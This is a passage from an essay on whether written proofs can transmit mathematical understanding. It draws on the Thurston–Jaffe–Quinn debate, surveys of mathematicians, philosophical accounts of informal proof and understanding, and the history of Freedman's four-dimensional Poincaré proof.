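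Benson Farb, one of Thurston's doctoral students, tells a story that partly supports his advisor's view. When Farb described the problem he planned to work on, Thurston squinted into the distance for two minutes and said that it was like a froth of bubbles with a bounded amount of interaction. Farb wrote this down but had no idea what it meant. He took three years to solve the problem, and then thought "Froth of bubbles. Bounded interaction" was the best short summary of his thesis. He had heard the key image from Thurston in person, but it became useful to him only through his own work.

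### Tao on rigour, Bessis on definitions

Tao also describes three stages in how mathematicians relate to formal detail as they train, according to *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a commentary on one of his posts. Students start in a pre-rigorous stage, where they might think of derivatives as slopes. In the rigorous stage, they learn to work precisely, with epsilons and deltas. By the end of graduate school, they ideally reach a post-rigorous stage, where they can think informally again without losing precision.

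In *On requests for career advice*, Tao warns that too many students get stuck in the middle stage, where they have discarded their first intuitions and can process mathematics only at a formal level. He says rigour should "destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". Ideally, every informal argument suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa. A reader who has reached that point can recover an idea from a page where a second-year student sees only symbols. Some complaints about text may therefore really be about the reader's stage of training.

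Tao also values writing. On the same page, he says that anyone who thinks they understand a piece of mathematics should be able to write down at least a sketch of it, and eventually a complete treatment. He recommends preparing lecture notes even if nobody else will read them. He also encourages people to attend talks, but warns them not to expect to understand everything.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) sharply attacks the mathematical profession's emphasis on theorems. David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, contrasts "official math", the derivation of theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the human part, which includes the mental techniques that mathematicians use but seldom discuss. He argues that the profession rewards only official math and gives definitions and exposition zero or negative value.

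Bessis's main example is a theorem from one of his own preprints, which he ranks as his second-best result. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and inventing a language that made it easy to state. He used one of those definitions in another paper to settle a well-known conjecture, and that paper made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

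This is strong testimony that mathematicians produce more than theorems, but it is a difficulty for the view that writing can't transmit the rest. Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, yet other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and its language appears in a 700-page book. But he never wrote down a proof of the theorem he ranks first, which he announced in an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He now thinks that claiming the theorem removed anyone else's incentive to write it up, which is the problem Jaffe and Quinn complained about.

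### The case for the written proof

The *Bulletin* printed more than a dozen other replies to Jaffe and Quinn alongside the debate with Thurston. In one, collected in Atiyah and colleagues, the algebraist Saunders Mac Lane recalls comparing methods with the geometer Michael Atiyah in Riyadh in 1982. Mac Lane started by getting the definitions clear, then saw what he could calculate with them, and finally arrived at theorems about structure. Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation, tried to guess what might be true, and reached the definitions last. They agreed completely that the goal was theorems with proofs, and Mac Lane concluded that mathematics "rests on proof" and that "proof is eternal."

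Mac Lane had also seen talk fail. He once went to a conference to find out how physicists were using a small result of his, and heard lectures on "topological quantum field theory" in which nobody defined the term. Someone told him that the term had come up at an earlier conference, so everybody knew it.

Atiyah thought Jaffe and Quinn too authoritarian and wanted young fields to develop in a more "buccaneering style". He pointed out that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was essentially faulty, and that mathematicians still honoured Hodge for the idea after better analysts had repaired the proof. But he agreed that authors must distinguish rigorous results from heuristic ones. Atiyah (2010), in *Advice to a Young Mathematician #1*, says a good example gives "insight and understanding", but insists that proof keeps its "cardinal role".

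Several other respondents in Atiyah and colleagues valued what a written proof does for people who aren't part of the experts' conversations. The historian Jeremy Gray worried about mathematicians far from the main research centres, who don't hear how heavily experts discount a speculative claim. James Glimm wanted scientific truth to be reproducible across distance, political boundaries and time. Karen Uhlenbeck thought mathematicians ought to publish "a clear and understandable paper written in a timely fashion", although she believed more of them suffer from narrowness than from too much rigour.

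Albert Schwarz gave an example in which the search for a proof produced the understanding. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated that the length of a certain curve agreed very closely with a kind of average of two numbers. He could have computed more digits to make the chance of a coincidence as small as he liked, but he looked for a proof instead. In the process he discovered properties of elliptic functions that Schwarz considers much more interesting than the original equality.

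Jaffe and Quinn had criticised René Thom's work for its lack of rigour, yet Thom held that it was unethical to use a result without understanding its proof. By understanding he meant "a thorough knowledge of all the arguments involved in the written proof". Thurston would probably not have accepted that definition, since a reader can know all the arguments and miss the idea. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "understanding" means.

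Hanna and Larvor quote mathematicians who put even more weight on the written record. Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, wrote that working with a proof assistant freed him from worrying about mistakes and how to convince other people. John Harrison, who works on formal proof, called the traditional social process of checking "an anachronism to be swept away by formalization".

Mac Lane, Glimm, Voevodsky and Harrison mainly praise written proofs for being reliable and permanent. Thurston could accept most of that and still hold that papers are a slow way to learn. Drach's habit of going back to the discoverers and Berlekamp's remark about his colleagues are more relevant because they concern how people learn, though both pieces of testimony are rather brief.

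### What surveys find

Hanna and Larvor count more than 900 citations of Thurston's essay across its four printings. They observe that writers have quoted the fifteen other replies in the debate far less, although equally famous mathematicians wrote them. They object to using one eminent person's remark to establish how mathematicians in general work. In their view, such a quotation can supply a hypothesis, but as evidence it shows only that the opinion is "discussable", since an expert of similar standing almost certainly holds the opposite one.

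Relying on famous names, which Hanna and Larvor criticise, is hard to give up. In *Mathematical Illustration*, Harriss and Stange (2026) argue for pictures and models as research tools, and admit partway through that they too have been telling their story through famous names. Bessis opens his essay with a line from Thurston.

Hanna and Larvor also argue that Thurston's reasoning, strictly speaking, applies only to new subjects, in which a pioneer has to teach people the ideas before anyone can check the proofs. This restriction fits his defence of how he published his work on three-manifolds, but it fits less well with his remarks about colloquia and about how long specialists need to read a paper, which also concern established fields.

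Hanna and Larvor cite surveys to show how much opinions vary. In 2016 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how well each of twenty adjectives described a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem states that if a finite set of points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a book of famously elegant proofs, but most respondents rated it below the midpoint for beauty. They fell into three groups. One found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third rated it low on everything. Neither field nor career stage explained the split.

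Opinions also varied with reputation. When Inglis and Aberdein repeated the experiment, they told half the participants where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew its source rated it as more beautiful, on average, than those who didn't. The information made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings.

Mathematicians did not always agree even on whether a proof was valid. Inglis and colleagues showed 109 mathematicians an undergraduate-level proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. Twenty-nine judged it valid and 80 invalid, and those who rejected it gave three different reasons. Some may have read it carelessly because they already knew the conclusion was true. In another study, Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked professors whether they accepted proof steps that rely on a graph. Very few accepted a step that depended on precise drawing, such as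 concluding from the graph of x − sin x that the function always increases. A little over half accepted steps that would still hold if the drawing were slightly distorted.

Hanna and Larvor caution against making too much of this disagreement, because researchers went looking for it and mathematicians agree about a great deal. The 2021 study of explanatory proofs supports their caution, since the average ratings from random halves of the mathematicians agreed almost perfectly. But individuals can agree much less than these averages do. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, two groups of 19 whose averages correlate at 0.95 could consist of individuals whose ratings correlate at only about 0.5. A group's average opinion can therefore be stable even if no single member reliably represents it, which is a good reason to prefer a survey to a quotation from one mathematician.

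None of these surveys measured whether mathematicians learn more from papers or from people. They weaken the case for generalizing from Thurston to other mathematicians, but they don't show that most would disagree with him. There is broader evidence that mathematicians value understanding. Harriss and Stange report that thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration of 2026, which says that mathematics produces "understanding, clarity, and judgment" as well as results. However, the signatures come only from people who agree, and someone who values understanding may still get it mostly from books.

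### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of the testimony comes from unusually successful people, often by design. Hadamard discounted the unknown respondents partly because he thought only first-rate mathematicians would dare to discuss their failures. Yet *Mathematicians on Creativity* points out that his own version of the questionnaire had no explicit question about failure. That book calls its own sample "the tail end of a distribution". Such a sample may suit a study of great discoveries, but a study of how understanding spreads needs the readers who got stuck, and Hadamard had set aside the group most likely to include them.

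Mathematicians also choose whether to answer, and a question about hidden ways of thinking attracts those who have vivid ones to report. Someone who thinks in symbols and writes down roughly what he thinks has little to add. Joseph Doob did reply to the 2002 survey, but he wrote that "Creative process is for the birds" and called himself a bad subject.

Even willing witnesses can misjudge their own understanding. Armand Borel recalled that he had once felt comfortable with Élie Cartan's work on differential forms, but after learning the modern approach, he "could hardly understand" what he had thought he understood (Atiyah and colleagues). Vivek Shende wrote on MathOverflow that some of his best thinking happens below consciousness and often gives him an answer without an explanation. Bessis recounts Jean-Pierre Serre saying that his paper on coherent sheaves had required no thinking and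 that his typewriter had produced the hundred pages by itself. Serre was describing how the writing felt, and he revealed very little about how he did it. In a 1933 lecture quoted by AKBAN, Einstein told anyone curious about theoretical physicists' methods to ignore their words and "fix your attention on their deeds".

Some testimony is easier to check, such as Tao's statement that his analogies are missing from his papers, which anyone can read. An author who compares a paper with what she had in mind is also in a better position to judge what it leaves out than a reader is to judge, years later, whether his understanding came from a book, a lecture or a month of calculation.

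Testimony that goes against a witness's own preferences deserves extra weight too. Berlekamp learned by talking but thought that most of his colleagues learned better from books. Mac Lane, who put written proof above everything else, conceded that the intuitions behind much of geometry and some neighbouring fields are intricate and "hard to reduce to paper". Thurston had also singled out geometry as hard to write down. Mac Lane was an algebraist and Thurston a geometer, and they took opposite sides in the debate, so their agreement is better evidence that some fields are harder to write down than others than either man's general view of mathematics.

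## Philosophical arguments about what a proof conveys

The philosopher Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, quotes Mac Lane as writing in 1986 that an ordinary proof is a sketch detailed enough for "a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof", and that the test of its correctness takes no account of its subject matter. Philosophers call this the standard view. Mac Lane granted that some geometric intuitions are hard to put on paper, but he did not think they affected whether a proof is correct. He added that an idea lies behind every substantial formal proof and that formalism should not obscure it. Larvor finds it odd to combine this claim with the standard view, because the idea is supposed to help readers understand the subject, yet the subject plays no part in the reasoning once someone has written out every step.

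On the standard view, an ordinary proof is a formal proof with most of the lines missing. If that were all it was, readers would have to get their understanding from somewhere else. Critics of the view think that ordinary proofs contain something that formal ones lack. They may be right even if Thurston is wrong about papers, since a printed proof may contain it too.

### Rav's oracle

The mathematician Yehuda Rav set off much of the current dispute in 1999 with a thought experiment, retold by Weatherall and Wolfson in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026). Mathematicians acquire an oracle that tells them whether any proposition is true. Someone who cares only about which theorems are true should welcome it. Rav thought it would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and they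 would no longer have a reason to look.

Larvor gives two proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and they show what an oracle would leave out. Euclid's proof relies on adding 1 to a product. For example, a prime greater than 4 can be found from 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1, which is 25. Dividing 25 by 2, 3 or 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be greater than 4 (25 = 5 × 5). The same trick works for any other number in place of 4. Christian Goldbach's proof of 1730 uses the Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, each of which is 2 more than the product of all the earlier ones. Any prime that divided two of them would also have to divide 2, but they are all odd, so no two share a prime factor. Since there are infinitely many Fermat numbers, there must also be infinitely many primes. Someone who asked the oracle whether there are infinitely many primes would learn that there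 are, but would learn neither trick. Rav calls such tricks topic-specific moves. Euclid's is useful in other proofs about whole numbers, but it doesn't work for continuous quantities such as lengths.

Rav's prediction about the end of mathematics is doubtful. Avigad points out that mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, so they would probably keep looking for proofs even with the oracle's answers. But this habit supports Rav's main point, since a second proof of a known theorem would be worthless if proofs conveyed only their conclusions. His point also counts in favour of text, because Euclid's trick and Goldbach's each fit into a few printed sentences and his argument gives no reason to prefer hearing them.

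Rav's second complaint is that formalising a proof cuts its link with its subject matter. Larvor's example is the definition of a continuous function, roughly one whose output changes only slightly when its input does. The formal definition begins "for any real ε there is a δ such that", while a teacher will say "for any real ε, *however small*". Larvor thinks those two words contain the thought that makes this a definition of continuity, and that the formal version lacks it. He notes that defenders of the standard view can reply that the formal proof works without the words, so they matter for understanding and not for truth. On either view, a writer can repair the omission by adding the two words to the text.

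### Formal proofs that nobody writes

The philosopher Jody Azzouni wanted to accept Rav's description of how mathematicians work and still give formal proofs a role. According to Larvor's *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), he proposed in 2004 that an ordinary proof indicates that a formal proof exists, rather than being one in disguise. This would explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct, because they would all be responding to the same facts about what is derivable. In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke offer as support their software, which turns simple prose proofs into formal derivations. While building it, they identified many ways in which parts of a prose proof indicate parts of a derivation.

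A program can make this translation, but that doesn't show that human readers do anything similar, and Azzouni himself came to doubt that they do. Hardly anyone writes the formal proofs in question, and in 2009 he admitted that he kept picturing mathematicians as unconsciously sensitive to "a background of nonexistent formal derivations". He gave up the idea of indication and spoke instead of inference packages, which bundle a person's assumptions about an object with a way of representing it, so that she can quickly see what follows when something changes. For instance, someone who pictures the square of dots growing sees at once that the new border has two sides and a corner. Larvor remarks that these packages sound rather like Rav's topic-specific moves.

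In *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, Fenner Tanswell argues that each ordinary proof corresponds to many different formal ones, too many for Azzouni's original purpose. In the short induction for odd numbers, for example, one person might define the sum by a rule that adds one term at a time and another as the total of a finite list, and either could work in set theory or in the different foundations that Lean uses. It is unclear which of the resulting derivations the ordinary proof indicates. Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad sees no difficulty here, because the more ways there are to formalise a proof, the more safely a reader can conclude that at least one exists. That is a good answer if formal proofs serve only to guarantee correctness, but not if the formal proof is supposed to reveal the true structure of the ordinary one, because then it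 matters which formal proof is the right one.

In his 2022 paper, Larvor questions Avigad about what kind of thing an ordinary proof is. If it is a string of symbols that abbreviates a longer string, as a line of computer code stands for many machine instructions, the standard view becomes trivial. If it has a meaning that readers must grasp, translating it into a formal proof is creative work. Larvor thinks Avigad wavers between these answers. Avigad notes that people who have read *Pride and Prejudice* can reliably describe the characters' motives but not the number of times the letter "p" occurs, and he thinks judging a proof is more like describing the motives. Larvor agrees, and adds that nobody would describe a plot as a compressed typescript.

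They agree more than this suggests. One wrong symbol ruins a formal proof, and Avigad asks how mathematicians can judge long proofs reliably. He answers that they write proofs in separate parts, highlight what is new, and use several routes to the same fact, so that a trained reader can catch and repair small mistakes. Larvor points out that none of this advice refers to formal proofs. It works because readers know what the proof is about. If so, people check ordinary proofs partly by understanding them, and a reader who approves every line without understanding the proof checks it less reliably.

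Larvor proposes that many steps in ordinary proofs are actions performed on things other than statements. One of his examples is a proof that the order of two knots on a string doesn't matter. If one knot is tight and the other is loose, the tight knot can slide through the loose one to the other side. Another example is a proof that any two potatoes have a closed loop of exactly the same size and shape somewhere on their skins. If you imagine pushing one potato into the other, the curve where their surfaces cross lies on both skins. The steps of a formal proof act only on formulas, so Larvor argues that such a proof must either leave out the sliding and pushing or misdescribe them.

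The examples make it plausible that a proof can work by getting its reader to do something. They don't show that speech conveys such proofs better than writing, because Larvor conveys the potato proof in a two-sentence footnote. A piece of string or a moving picture might help someone who has trouble imagining the knots, but a video can provide these just as a person demonstrating the proof at a blackboard can.

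### What correctness leaves out

Weatherall, a philosopher, and Wolfson, a mathematician, both at the University of California, Irvine, published the most recent attack on the standard view in February 2026. They say that a proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the jobs proofs do in helping mathematicians find things out, and they argue that formal correctness is not enough for this. A correct proof may establish something trivial, something about structures unconnected with the rest of mathematics, or an interesting theorem in a way that no human can follow. They think a valuable proof shows why its theorem is true by connecting it with results and techniques that its readers already know.

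A defender of the standard view can accept all this, since the view concerns what makes a proof correct, not whether a correct proof is worth reading. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that some versions of the view are compatible with their argument, but they reject the idea that proofs work *because* they correspond to formal ones. Logicians designed formal systems to fit arguments that mathematicians already accepted. Weatherall and Wolfson say that treating those systems as the reason the arguments work is like claiming that the earth follows its orbit because our theory of gravity predicts that it will.

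Weatherall and Wolfson also deny that formal correctness is necessary. Poincaré's founding paper on topology, which Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised, was full of errors. One was the claim that a certain algebraic test distinguishes the three-dimensional sphere from similar spaces. Poincaré later found another space that passes the test, and this discovery led to the Poincaré conjecture and a century of important work. The paper may well have frustrated its first readers and still conveyed more to later ones than most correct papers do. But Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an argument with so serious an error isn't a proof, so the example shows only that failed proofs can also be valuable.

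Their most radical claim is that the value of proof lies in making, refining and checking proofs, not in the finished documents. They write that the marks on the page "do not signal anything at all" without the activity that produced them. Taken literally, this would mean that text can't transmit understanding, which their own examples make hard to believe. They recount how Gottlob Frege learned from a letter by Bertrand Russell that the foundations of his life's work were contradictory. Frege could follow the letter because he was an expert, though he had taken no part in producing it. A reader evidently needs some experience of mathematics, but doesn't need to have shared in the work behind a particular text.

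Tanswell and Berg (2025) make a related argument that a proof by an AI language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. But if a person and a program happened to write the same proof word for word, a reader could learn the same idea from either copy, though the proof's origin may affect whether people are entitled to believe its conclusion.

### The Tortoise's notebook

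Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain …*, argues that the view of a proof as a recipe for a formal one leads to a regress. On that view, the ordinary proof has to convince readers that a suitable formal proof exists. This is itself a mathematical conclusion and needs its own proof. If that proof is also a recipe, the same problem arises again, so at some point a proof must convince people in some way other than by being a recipe.

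Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who had taught mathematics at Oxford, described a more basic regress in 1895. In his short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the two characters discuss an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

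The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

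Carroll's argument also applies to the last step of the induction for odd numbers. A reader who accepts that the statement holds for 1, and that if it holds for 1 it holds for 2, still has to conclude that it holds for 2. If the rule for drawing that conclusion is written down as another statement, she still needs a rule to apply to that statement. This is why formal systems need at least one rule as well as axioms, and in a proof assistant the rules are instructions that the computer carries out. Carroll's dialogue shows that every written proof, even a fully formal one, depends on a skill that its statements don't supply.

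The regress doesn't show that a text cannot teach the skill. Adding premises won't teach it, but a textbook can also work through several examples, set exercises and print the answers. People who have never seen a proof by induction learn the pattern from books in this way. They must already be able to read and to follow a simple "if", so teaching has to start from some skill, but the regress doesn't limit how much more they can learn from a book. It also gives no reason to prefer conversation to text, since Achilles is talking to the Tortoise face to face and his spoken premises work no better than the written ones.

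Carroll's regress also can't explain how someone can check a proof without understanding it. The Tortoise fails to draw an inference that any proof-checking program would draw. Readers who approve all five steps of the induction but miss its idea have drawn every inference correctly, so they must be missing something else.

### Poincaré on the order of the steps

In a 1908 passage that Avigad quotes, Poincaré complained about such readers, to whom correct steps still seem "engendered by caprice" and not the work of a mind that keeps the goal in view throughout. The argument behind his complaint is that a step's correctness depends only on the step and what comes before it, while its purpose depends on where the whole proof is going. A reader can therefore check that every line is correct without ever considering its purpose.

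For example, suppose someone inserts a pointless line, n² + n = n(n + 1), between steps 3 and 4 of the induction. The equation is true, and the proof remains correct. A reader who checks line by line will approve it, but one who sees that the proof is comparing the next odd number with the gap between two squares will ask why it is there.

Mac Lane made much the same observation in 1935. *Rationality in Mathematical Proofs* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) quotes him as writing that a proof is not a haphazard collection of steps, and that each step "is taken for some specific purpose". An author can state these purposes in writing. For steps 3 and 4, the author could write, "We now show that adding the next odd number takes us from one square to the next." Some readers might treat this sentence as just one more fact, but they could do the same with a spoken remark. Poincaré's argument is therefore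 a strong objection to printing a bare list of steps, but not to print itself, and most ordinary proofs already include some remarks of this kind.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Whether text could ever be enough depends on what readers are supposed to gain from it. Weatherall and Wolfson decline to define understanding, but Avigad has worked on the question for two decades, most recently in a chapter of April 2026. He starts from how people use the word. A teacher explaining what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will list the problems the student can solve, the kinds of reasoning she can carry out and the theorems she can apply correctly. Avigad likewise treats understanding a concept as a set of abilities. Understanding groups, the algebraic structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, includes being able to state the definition, recognise examples, tell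 different types apart and use theorems about them. No list is final, and what counts as understanding for a student may not be enough for an expert. Avigad sees this looseness as a strength because it matches how people use the word.

He considered describing understanding as a set of methods, almost like computer programs, but found that too detailed. Someone who recognises a claim about numbers as a case of a general theorem in algebra has understood something, however she came to recognise it. Abilities can still depend on one another. To add 47 and 85, for example, a child must be able to add single digits and keep track of tens and units.

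Avigad's list of abilities involved in understanding a proof includes justifying each inference and discovering the proof and others like it. Someone who understands the induction for odd numbers should be able to rebuild it from the statement alone and prove similar formulas. Someone who understands the bordered square should be able to explain why each border has two more dots than the last, and work out the number of dots in the shell of a cube. These abilities overlap but differ, since the algebra extends to fourth powers more easily than the picture does.

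On this account, text can transmit understanding if people can gain the relevant abilities by reading, and they plainly gain some of them that way. Avigad deliberately sets aside how a brain or a computer produces an ability, and his theory gives no special weight to abilities acquired in conversation. But a page can only describe an ability, and most readers will have to practise before they have it. The account therefore suggests that a printed proof followed by the cube problem would teach more than the proof alone, and that a lecture without problems would have the same weakness as a bare proof.

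### Understanding as seeing the plan

Hamami and Morris build their account on the purposes that Poincaré and Mac Lane thought were missing. In Avigad's summary, they hold that understanding a proof means seeing it as the execution of a rational plan and being able to reconstruct a rational process that would produce it. They too describe understanding partly as an ability, specifically the one that Poincaré's readers lacked.

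The plan of the induction is to confirm the first case and then show that adding the next odd number turns one square into the next. The plan of the bordered square is to count the same dots in two ways, by rows and by borders. Each plan takes one sentence to write, so text can evidently convey it. If papers often fail to convey their plans, it may be because they omit that sentence.

However, readers can grasp a plan at too general a level. "Use induction, then do the algebra" correctly describes thousands of proofs, and someone who knows only that much about the odd-number proof will make little progress with cubes. The induction also begins with n² already in place, so readers can't see where it came from. Rebecca Morris, who helped develop the plan account, calls a proof motivated if its presentation helps readers see how they could have anticipated each step. The bordered square is better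 motivated than the induction because adding the borders builds the square. An author could motivate the induction nearly as well by first listing the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 and inviting readers to guess the rule.

### Understanding as grasping an explanation

In 1978, the philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. Avigad doesn't reduce understanding to explanation, and says mathematicians also value proofs for being simple, general or deep, but he gives a good example of the distinction. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², the product 65 is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². This uses only school algebra, but it makes the theorem look like a coincidence.

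The other proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi, a measure of its size, is a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows in one line. Someone who understands this can extend the idea to numbers of the form a² + 2b². Replacing i with a square root of −2 makes the norm a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of this form should also have this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

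Philosophers disagree about whether a proof by induction can explain why a theorem is true. In 2009 Marc Lange argued that in general it cannot. The usual inductive proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² starts at 1 and works upwards. But a proof could also start at 5, where 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and work downwards as well as upwards, since subtracting the last odd number, 2n − 1, turns n² into (n − 1)². If the first proof shows that the theorem holds for 5 because it holds for 1, the second shows that it holds for 1 because it holds for 5. Lange reasons that they cannot both be right, because two facts cannot explain each other, and that neither proof has a better claim to be explanatory than the other.

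This argument does not apply to the bordered square, because a person can see the borders in a square of any size without first considering a smaller one. But Lange's conclusion seems too harsh even when applied to the induction. The gap between successive squares surely explains the theorem, and the induction includes that gap in step 4. Pictures do not have a general advantage here either, judging by the research mathematicians who ranked a visual proof near the bottom for explanatory value.

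This account is the most favourable of the three to text, because people can write an explanation down. "Each odd number is exactly the border that enlarges the square" explains the theorem in eleven words. But a reader might take that sentence on trust and so know what the explanation is without grasping it. The natural way to check is to see whether she can use it on something new, such as the cube. The account therefore still has to refer to abilities to distinguish a reader who grasps the explanation from one who only knows what it is.

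### Intuition

Two people may be able to solve the same problems, one by seeing immediately what to try and the other by slow search. D'Alessandro and Stevens, in *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, argue that the first person understands the subject better. They define mature intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference. Fluent inference takes little conscious effort, although the capacity for it may have taken years to develop. They quote a similar idea from Poincaré, who said that mathematicians need a faculty that "makes us see the end from afar" to choose among the many procedures open to them.

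D'Alessandro and Stevens argue against the view that how well people understand a subject depends only on what they know and believe about it. They imagine two students, Yann and Zev, who learn exactly the same facts in a first-year calculus course. Yann can quickly spot a promising way to tackle an unfamiliar integral, while Zev has little feel for this. They conclude that Yann understands calculus better, although he knows no more than Zev. One could object that Yann must also know something about which methods suit which problems. They reply that Yann is ready to form such beliefs when a problem comes up, but doesn't hold them beforehand.

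The reply is persuasive, and it removes the easy argument that if understanding were only knowledge, a book could transmit all of it by stating the relevant facts to an attentive and trusting reader. But Yann and Zev took the same course, presumably with a teacher as well as a textbook, so being taught in person didn't give Zev what he is missing either.

D'Alessandro and Stevens also offer a real case from chess. They say the former world champion Magnus Carlsen had better intuition than his rivals but no more knowledge, partly because he had trained for an estimated 18 years, compared with 26 and 33 for two other leading players. This is weaker evidence because years of training are a poor measure of how much a player knows.

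Their most useful example is a trainee teacher, Alexandria, whom Stevens interviewed four times about shapes that grow. To judge how a surface area changes with height, Alexandria imagined cutting the surface into strips of equal height and asked whether they were getting bigger. This gave her the right answers for a cylinder and a cone. She then considered a cap on a sphere, growing from a point to a hemisphere. Because the cap gets wider, she concluded that each strip adds more area than the last. Every strip actually adds the same amount, because the area of a cap is 2πR times its height, where R is the radius of the sphere. Her intuition became more reliable later in the interviews, when she connected her images with a formula for surface area and thought about which quantities in it were changing.

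Alexandria's picture misled her, and symbols that anyone can print helped to correct it. Her progress conflicts with the common complaint that formulas hide the picture. But one student's case can't establish a general rule, and she also had an interviewer to talk to.

### Whether abilities are only signs

D'Alessandro and Stevens agree with Avigad that people who understand a subject tend to have certain abilities, but they leave open whether the abilities *are* the understanding or only signs of it, as a high temperature is a sign of an infection. If they are only signs, listing what people can do would not tell us what they have understood.

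Avigad replies that this objection mistakes the abilities he has in mind for outward behaviour. He uses them to describe how a person's reasoning is organised, including which abilities draw on which others. Such a description can explain why someone solves one problem and fails at another, which a mere sign cannot do. A student who has memorised 3n² + 3n + 1 will give the right answer to the cube problem. On Avigad's account she has one isolated ability, so he can predict that she will fail when asked where the 3n comes from or what happens with fourth powers.

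The harder case is a reasoner that answers nearly everything correctly but seems to lack understanding. D'Alessandro and Stevens imagine an AI system, Alpha, which has no stored beliefs but gets a strong and usually correct feeling about the answer to any mathematical question, without access to the source of that feeling. They credit Alpha with some understanding. Avigad could also credit it with some, though not much, because the abilities he requires include justifying one's steps, and Alpha cannot say where its answers come from.

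Whether abilities are understanding or only evidence of it makes little difference to how to test for transmission, because the examiner has to set a good variety of new problems either way. The disagreement matters more for teaching. If abilities are only evidence, students drilled until they pass every test might still not understand. If Avigad is right that the abilities are the understanding, then drilling students on a wide enough range of problems, including problems about why a method works, teaches them to understand.

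Some abilities are too broad for any such test. *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding*, a 2006 blog post by the philosopher David Corfield, discusses Oliver Petersen's suggestion, based on Wittgenstein's philosophy, that understanding mathematics is no more than knowing the permitted moves in a kind of game. Corfield thinks that Thurston understood three-manifolds in a further sense. Corfield trusted him to introduce the right new concepts and conjectures, and so to improve the game itself. This is still an ability, so it fits Avigad's account, but it takes years to show. A published proof is poor training for it, because the author normally prints the definitions that worked and leaves out those that were tried and abandoned.

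## Cases in which written proofs did or did not suffice

Philosophers mostly base their arguments on proofs a few lines long, but specialists can spend years working through a research paper. Michael Freedman, Grigori Perelman and Shinichi Mochizuki each announced a solution to a famous problem in writing that few people could follow at first. As a teenager, Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a book with hardly any proofs.

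### Freedman and the disc embedding theorem

In 1981 Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any four-dimensional space loosely equivalent to a sphere is topologically the same as one. The central step, the disc embedding theorem, is about pulling surfaces apart. In four dimensions two surfaces typically meet at separate points, as two curves do on paper, and each crossing counts as +1 or −1 depending on its direction. Suppose two surfaces cross twice, once with each sign, so that the total is 0. The standard way to separate them is to find a Whitney disc, a flat disc whose edge runs from one crossing to the other along the first surface and back along the second. Pushing one surface across the disc removes both crossings.

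In higher dimensions the disc has room to avoid crossing itself, but in four dimensions it may not have enough. In the 1970s Andrew Casson proposed repairing each self-crossing with another disc, which may also cross itself and need further discs, without end. He showed that the resulting infinite tower, now known as a Casson handle, is equivalent in a loose sense to a thickened flat disc. Freedman needed the stronger result that the two are homeomorphic, meaning that their points match up one to one without tearing. He found a large region common to both, which he compares to a map with holes in it. He then shrank each unexplored part to a point and argued that this did not change the topology of either object.

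Freedman spent about half his working time for seven years on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In *PC4 at Age 40* (2021), he recalls that when he came to write the proof, he had many mental pictures but no notes, and had never chosen letters for the spaces and maps. Other people found the written proof hard to understand. When he tried to explain it in person, he did not know where to begin.

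In August 1981 Freedman sent a 20-page handwritten outline to Robert Edwards, an expert on the shrinking methods it used. Edwards read it on a flight to Los Angeles and couldn't make sense of it. He told the topologist Robion Kirby in 2019 that he was used to Freedman's style and knew "you had to hear it from him in person". Yet Freedman's two evening talks at a conference in San Diego that week baffled the whole audience. When Freedman explained his boldest step to a smaller group, Jim Cannon, another expert, told him it was nonsense.

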